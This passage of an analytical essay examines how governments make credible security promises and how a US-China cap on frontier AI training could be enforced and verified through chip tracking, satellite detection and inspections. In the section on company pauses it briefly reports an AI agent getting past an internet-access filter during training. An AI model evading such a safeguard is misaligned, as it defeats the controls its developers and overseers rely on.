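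Their answer starts from civil wars, where a government may want to end the violence but its opponents know it could return to atrocities when that next seemed useful. Joining the court makes it riskier for leaders to order atrocities again, because the prosecutor can open a case without a government's request, heads of state have no immunity, and a state can't opt out of the rules it dislikes when it joins. A government that refers rebels to the court also exposes its own officials to investigation.

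If this explanation is right, the states that most need outside help should be keen to join. Democracies with recent civil conflict should be reluctant, because they can already punish offenders at home and would give up control for little benefit. Peaceful democracies can join at almost no risk. Simmons and Danner find this pattern. Among countries with a recent civil war, autocracies with little accountability were more likely to join than democracies, other things being equal. Joining was also associated with tentative steps towards peace in the countries whose promises were otherwise least believable.

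Joining the International Criminal Court may be a sign that a government already wanted peace, and leaders can still withdraw their countries. Burundi and the Philippines left after the prosecutor began looking into killings there. But the court keeps its authority over crimes committed while a state was a member. In March 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the former president who had withdrawn the country, and sent him to The Hague.

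By this logic, China has more to gain than the United States from letting an outside body enforce a training limit, because it has fewer domestic ways to make its promise believable. The body might have inspectors who could publish their findings without Beijing's permission, or hold a deposit of chips. But neither China nor the United States has joined the court, and great powers have more reason than most states to expect that they can manage without such help. A president acting alone would also benefit, because a successor could not stop cooperating with the inspectors without other states noticing.

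### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for a treaty or a matching promise from Moscow. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, and by 1973 the government had destroyed its weapons stockpile.

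When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he thought he could do without them. His advisers considered them unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research might also have shown poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, on which tens of thousands of people eventually worked. In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, to hide much of the work. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated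 meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

It is hard to know what Soviet leaders believed about Nixon's promise, because much of the evidence comes from memoirs. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it and had assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme too. He says he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no sign of weapons work.

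The United States may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. Nobody has shown how much these reports influenced Soviet decisions. Soviet biologists also wanted the work because military money let them rebuild a science that Stalin's government had crippled. Moscow might also have gone ahead even if it had believed the American promise, because a secret arsenal would have given it a greater advantage if the United States had none.

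Some American officials also disobeyed Nixon, even though his order was clear. In 1975, about five years after the order, a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that people at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. This breach was trivial compared with what the Soviet Union was doing, but nobody in Moscow had the job of exposing violations there.

Nixon's promise was honest and easy for him to keep, but it apparently did not convince the people he most needed to convince. A president who ordered government laboratories to stop training very large AI models might have the same problem. China's security services would ask where he had moved the work, and closing the known laboratories would not answer that question.

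### Bush and Gorbachev cut without a treaty

The nuclear cuts of 1991 went much better. In July of that year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It had taken nine years to negotiate and did not take effect until December 1994. In August, a coup by hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev. President Bush's advisers worried about who would control thousands of smaller Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up, and a treaty would take too long.

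On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to respond in kind, and on 5 October Gorbachev announced broadly similar cuts. By one common estimate, the two countries withdrew about 17,000 weapons from service.

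Neither Bush nor Gorbachev needed a legislative vote to make the cuts, and neither accepted inspections. Gorbachev lost office when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, but Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, confirmed the cuts in January 1992 and added to them. In July Bush reported that American forces had finished the withdrawals he had ordered.

The promises held up because each government wanted to cut its smaller warheads whatever the other did, since they were hard to guard and had lost much of their purpose when the Cold War ended. Each country also kept thousands of long-range weapons, so being cheated would not have left it helpless. These conditions are close to ideal for a promise made without a legislature. A cap on the most valuable AI models would meet neither condition unless both governments had come to see those models as a danger to themselves. A serious accident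 could convince them, and the two leaders could then halt their countries' largest training runs in days, provided the US president already had the legal power to stop private companies.

The informal arrangement held up less well. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its cuts, Russia said it had done what it promised, and without inspections nobody could settle the matter. A legislature that has never approved a limit may also help to undo it. The United States has been moving back towards nuclear missiles at sea, and in December 2023 Congress required the Pentagon to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, although President Biden opposed it.

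### Xi and Obama on commercial hacking

The 2015 promise on commercial hacking is the closest of these cases to AI, since it involved the same two countries, private companies and computers. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to help its own companies. The promise still allowed ordinary spying for national security.

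Obama had put pressure on China beforehand. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington for several days of talks. Beijing therefore had a reason to agree and could expect a penalty if it ignored the deal.

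Intrusions did fall, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and counted about 60 break-ins by them in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The American charges may have started the decline, and Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over freelance hacking. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so part of the drop may reflect hackers becoming better at hiding.

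By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken its word. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation. By then Obama had left office and the Trump administration had started a trade war, so China had less to lose by offending Washington.

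The promise probably contributed to two or three years of restraint, at least in the hacking that outsiders could see. A similar period of restraint in AI training would be worthwhile if governments used it to build a more durable agreement. The promise would need more careful wording, though, because a government that promises not to "knowingly support" a forbidden training run can always claim that it didn't know.

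### China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first

China's longest-running security promise dates from 16 October 1964, when it carried out its first nuclear test and declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or in any circumstances. Every Chinese leader since has kept the policy, although no election or independent legislature has ever protected it. A one-party government can therefore maintain a stated promise for decades.

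Many people in Washington don't believe China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would survive a war that China was losing. In February 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that he could "drive a truck through" it. China might decide, for example, that an enemy attack on its nuclear missiles with conventional weapons counted as nuclear first use. China has also never come close to using nuclear weapons, so it has had little occasion to break the promise.

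For decades, China's nuclear forces were better evidence than its statements that it would not use nuclear weapons first. China had a small arsenal and stored most warheads apart from their missiles, so it could not easily have launched a surprise attack, and such an attack could not have disarmed the United States. That evidence has weakened as the arsenal has grown. The Pentagon estimated China's warhead stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by 2024, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. The buildup doesn't break China's promise, and Beijing can reply that it needs a larger force to survive an American first strike, but a larger force would also make striking first more useful to China.

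The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because it wants allies to believe that it might do so to defend them. China proposed a treaty on mutual no first use in 2024, and Washington showed little interest. With AI, too, American officials would probably judge China more by its equipment than by its statements. If China promised to cap training while building data centres ten times larger than it needed under the cap, they would assume that it was preparing to lift the cap.

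### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

The newest promise of this kind is the Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day and added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

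No joint text records the agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's description, but it is broader, doesn't mention military decisions, and presents the idea as Xi's proposal.

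An earlier understanding had firmer support. When Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, both governments published accounts in which the two leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrow enough for most people to understand. The promise Bessent described covers far more, and his wording changed within a single interview. A rule that humans take part in "any" military decision might forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while a rule about "major" actions probably would not.

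He also said that no major operation should be "launched" without a human being involved. A general could satisfy that by approving an attack in the morning and letting software choose the targets for the rest of the day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. They would then be involved in decisions that the machine was effectively making.

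American law doesn't settle these questions either. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI, and that neither has passed. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could follow the Shenzhen understanding, but Chinese officers have no obvious way to tell whether it does.

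Trump's remarks that week would also have puzzled Beijing. At the summit he rejected global regulation of AI. Afterwards, as Frudd reports, he told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the White House on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails", but also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his preferred abbreviation for AI). Any of these could be American policy. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust a training limit would probably worry most about the last remark, because a leader who thinks the winner takes everything has a strong reason to cheat.

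The understanding also depends heavily on two men. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump is 80 and has two years left in office. His administration is also divided, so his personal promise doesn't guarantee that the rest of the government will act in the same spirit. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, and an economist quoted in the same article saw Trump as Beijing's best hope of stopping further curbs.

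A rival can learn only a little from a promise that is so easy to make. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that China intends to keep humans in control. If a sincere Chinese government would agree to the understanding 95% of the time and an insincere one 85% of the time, agreement would raise Washington's estimate to about 53%. Now suppose the promise required each side to let foreign officers watch its command exercises, and that a sincere government would accept this 70% of the time and an insincere one 20%. Acceptance would then raise the estimate to about 78%.

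Beijing and Washington can learn even less about a training limit from the Shenzhen promise. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Their next meeting is due in December, when Miami hosts the Group of 20 summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their officials could at least write the promise into the plan. If the plan defined a major military action, each government would first have to get its own armed forces to accept the definition, and the other government could learn something from whether it succeeded.

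## Whether companies comply and whether a rival can check

Governments command their own armed forces, but private companies do most frontier AI training. A US president could promise Beijing a training limit in good faith and then find that he had no legal power to make OpenAI or Google keep it. That would be involuntary defection, much as if the Senate had rejected a treaty he meant to honour. Even if the companies complied, Beijing would still need a way to check.

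### Whether Washington could make companies stop

In December 2026 no federal law set a ceiling on training, and the government's main arrangements with AI companies were voluntary. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the government asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government would get this access only after the training that a limit is supposed to prevent. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum four days later as a turn towards caution.

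On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it, and none of the reported terms limits training. The auditors could still help with a later limit if they had to tell the government how much computation each training run used.

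Some US states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. But no state law caps training.

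The fines would also have to be much larger. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single run. Suppose a company expects a forbidden run to earn it $2 billion and sees a 50% chance of being caught. If it could keep the earnings, only a fine of more than $4 billion would deter it. Prison terms for executives, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, might work better.

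Trump has tried to remove the state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House (2026) then proposed a national framework that would override them without creating a new regulator, but Congress has not enacted it. Beijing might welcome an override if a strict federal limit replaced the state laws. Without such a limit, American developers would have fewer legal duties, and fewer people in government would know what those developers were doing.

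*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could build up control in stages. Companies would at first have to notify it of planned frontier runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres used their chips. A company that refused oversight could lose the right to acquire enough chips for a frontier run. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, because almost nobody else can afford the largest runs. That would change if better methods made frontier training cheap.

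### Companies that paused by choice

AI companies halted some of their own training in 2026, so a halt is at least practicable. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an AI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

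Each company chose when to stop and what to include, and could restart without anyone's permission. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its new safeguards, but OpenAI would also decide whether that condition had been met.

Anthropic had already weakened a more general promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Governments doubt each other's promises because they too might drop a limit to keep up with rivals. A federal law could relieve Anthropic's worry about OpenAI, but not its worry about Chinese developers.

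The September incident also suggests that a company may not know everything its own computers are doing. If an American company broke a limit, Beijing might not know whether the company had disobeyed, lost control of its systems, or acted with Washington's quiet approval. An agreement could avoid disputes over this by making each government responsible for every training run on its territory, whoever started it.

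### How much a government can safely reveal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state could remove a rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. States refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help the rival win a war. A workable deal needs enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

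Leaving out discounting, a state in their model has no reason to cheat when:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if punished.

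Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10 and k is 1. The rival needs to detect at least 38% of attempts if G is 30, and at least 75% if G is 45. If the state under inspection can't safely allow enough access for a detection rate above 60%, a deal is possible when G is 30 but not when it is 45. So a government that expects to gain more from an AI breakthrough would have to give its rival more access.

The model also implies that a deal is always possible if inspectors learn nothing useful except whether the other side is cheating, even when cheating could quickly bring a decisive new weapon. The rival would discover the attempt at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This is encouraging for AI, but it depends on inspectors detecting cheating almost perfectly.

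In practice inspectors usually learn much more. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question members of the office that guarded him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

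Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies could count battleships in the dockyards. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem for intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that they could not let Soviet inspectors into their own most sensitive factories. They later devised a sensor for a single missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

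AI inspectors would need something similar, because a data centre may hold secret training methods, finished models and customers' data. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest for technologies that are widespread in both the economy and the armed forces and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. AI fits that description well. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing to the US armed forces as well as to civilian customers.

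### Which ceilings are easiest to check

Ceilings on training computation in proposed agreements differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored building. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, were each trained with at least four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

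Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare this with other proposals. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^25, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, propose 10^27.

A lower ceiling is safer if everyone keeps to it, but a smaller hidden site is enough to break it. The table shows how long a secret group of chips would take to reach each ceiling if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example. That speed is somewhat high for an H100.

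| Ceiling (operations) | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10^27 | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. A site that size uses 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

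A ceiling of 10^27 would therefore be fairly easy to police with satellites, since a site small enough to escape them would need years to exceed it. A ceiling of 10^24 would be hard to police this way because such a site could exceed it in a couple of days. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government making a serious effort might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold depends on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

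Better training methods weaken any fixed ceiling and would also make checking harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Each time governments lowered the ceiling to keep up, inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

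For this reason the proposal would also restrict research into better training methods. Inspectors would interview the people capable of such research, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. A US law that stopped researchers from publishing would face a First Amendment challenge, so a court might strike down a restriction that a president had promised China.

### Keeping track of the chips

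Governments could track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, three companies make the specialised memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. China makes some AI chips of its own, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

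Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. A small fraction of those would be enough for a large secret training run. An inspector also can't work out which building a chip is in just from knowing who owns it.

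### How ready the methods are

After inspectors find the chips, they still need to know what the chips are doing. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections. Uranium for a bomb is much more enriched than uranium for a power station, and inspectors can measure the difference. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions.

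The table compares the main ways to monitor known chips. Most of the estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (2024), who assumed strong political support.

| Method | What the inspectors learn | What the owner has to reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching them with cameras | Whether declared chips are still there | The building and equipment | Under a year |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | 2 to 4 years |
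| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the chips could take part in a large run | Network equipment, but no code | Possible with small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Whether the chips did what the owner declared | Code and models, inside a data centre that both sides trust | No such data centre exists yet |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is following the rules | Very little, if it works as designed | 2 to 3 years |

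Slowing the connections between groups of chips looks like the best option for an agreement that governments need soon. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the model. They send much less when answering a question in text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of about 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The limit might also block legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication might get around it.

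Repeating a sample of the work would give stronger evidence, but someone would have to load the developer's code onto a computer that the rival also trusts. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments might eventually guard such code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a method that catches more cheating may also reveal more than the code's owner can safely allow.

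In principle, a developer could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a training run followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) estimates very roughly that such a proof would multiply the computation needed by 500,000.

The secure processor is a more practical attempt at the same thing. It would check each chip's activity on the spot, block forbidden work, and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest publishing the whole design so that every government could check it for hidden weaknesses. The two sides would also have to trust whoever manufactured it.

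The easiest thing for inspectors to verify is that a chip is switched off. A complete shutdown would therefore be simpler to check than a ceiling on training, but it would also stop the models that customers depend on, because companies run them on the same chips.

Any of these methods could also produce false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman leave out of their model. If inspectors monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, they would have ten innocent sites to investigate each time. Each investigation would require more access, and a politician who wanted to leave the agreement could cite any of them as evidence of cheating.

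### What an open society gives away

China can learn a lot about American data centres without sending inspectors. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air. It counted 35 gas turbines, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15, and heat images showed that most of them were running. The group was worried about air pollution, but a foreign intelligence officer could use the same pictures to estimate how many chips the site could power.

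American courts also expose private information, as when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public years of emails among its founders. Congress can question executives under oath, and California's law protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be among the more effective checks, partly because they work for almost any kind of rule. But an engineer who exposed a secret Chinese training run would risk prison for revealing state secrets.

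Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that, in general, inspections harm a country's security less when its press is free and civilian companies run the sites, because outsiders already know much of what the inspectors would see. In a closed state, an inspector might also learn about corruption, military weakness or disputes among officials. Civilian companies own most large AI data centres in China too, so the difference between open and closed states may be smaller for AI than for weapons.

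But US openness has often failed to expose secret government programmes quickly. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. That June a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents showing that the agency had been collecting their phone records for years. A free press eventually revealed the truth, but a large training run can take only a few weeks, so it could finish before the press exposed it.

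The government's current reviews of AI models are also secret. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework that supports his June order. A foreign government can't tell how strict a review is without reading the rules. It also couldn't tell how strict a training limit was if the exemptions were classified.

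Chinese officials may not believe what they read in American newspapers. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, but Soviet biologists assumed that it continued in secret. An official who is used to a controlled press may suspect that an American report of compliance is part of a deception. He is more likely to believe a leak that embarrasses Washington, so American openness may do more to expose cheating than to prove compliance.

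The difference in openness could also make a deal harder to negotiate. The United States would need inspectors in China to learn what China can partly learn from American permits, lawsuits and newspapers. China would therefore give up more secrets than it gained, and American negotiators might have to offer something in return, such as looser controls on chip sales.

### Whether inspections can replace trust

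Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political instability can make rivals more willing to agree to inspections. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement. A change in the rival's politics may make it less sure, so that a deal seems worth the risk if close monitoring guards against cheating. When friendly states become less sure of each other, they tend instead to replace informal understandings with written agreements and modest exchanges of information.

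Vaynman gives the 1987 missile treaty as an example. Reagan was in political trouble after the Iran-Contra scandal, in which his officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran, and after his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Soviet advisers wondered whether he had become more serious about cooperation, and Americans wondered the same about Gorbachev. Chinese officials might ask similar questions about Trump after the November 2026 elections. By this argument, the turnover that makes American promises look unreliable could also give the two countries a chance to reach an agreement with strict inspections.

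Inspectors can report what a government is doing now, but not what its successor will do. They mainly provide earlier warning, which matters because slow detection makes cheating more attractive in the repeated game. They can't stop a government from expelling them and starting a large training run the next day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips still exist, the time between expulsion and a large run could be dangerously short. A rival would then rely on sanctions or stronger measures, or on institutions inside the other country that made such a decision difficult.

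Inspections also depend on domestic law. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that let international inspectors into private American factories, and those inspections began only in 2000. The law requires a warrant if an owner refuses a surprise inspection. It also lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. If Congress put the same clause in a law on AI inspections, the Chinese government would have to trust the president not to use it at the data centres it most wanted to see.
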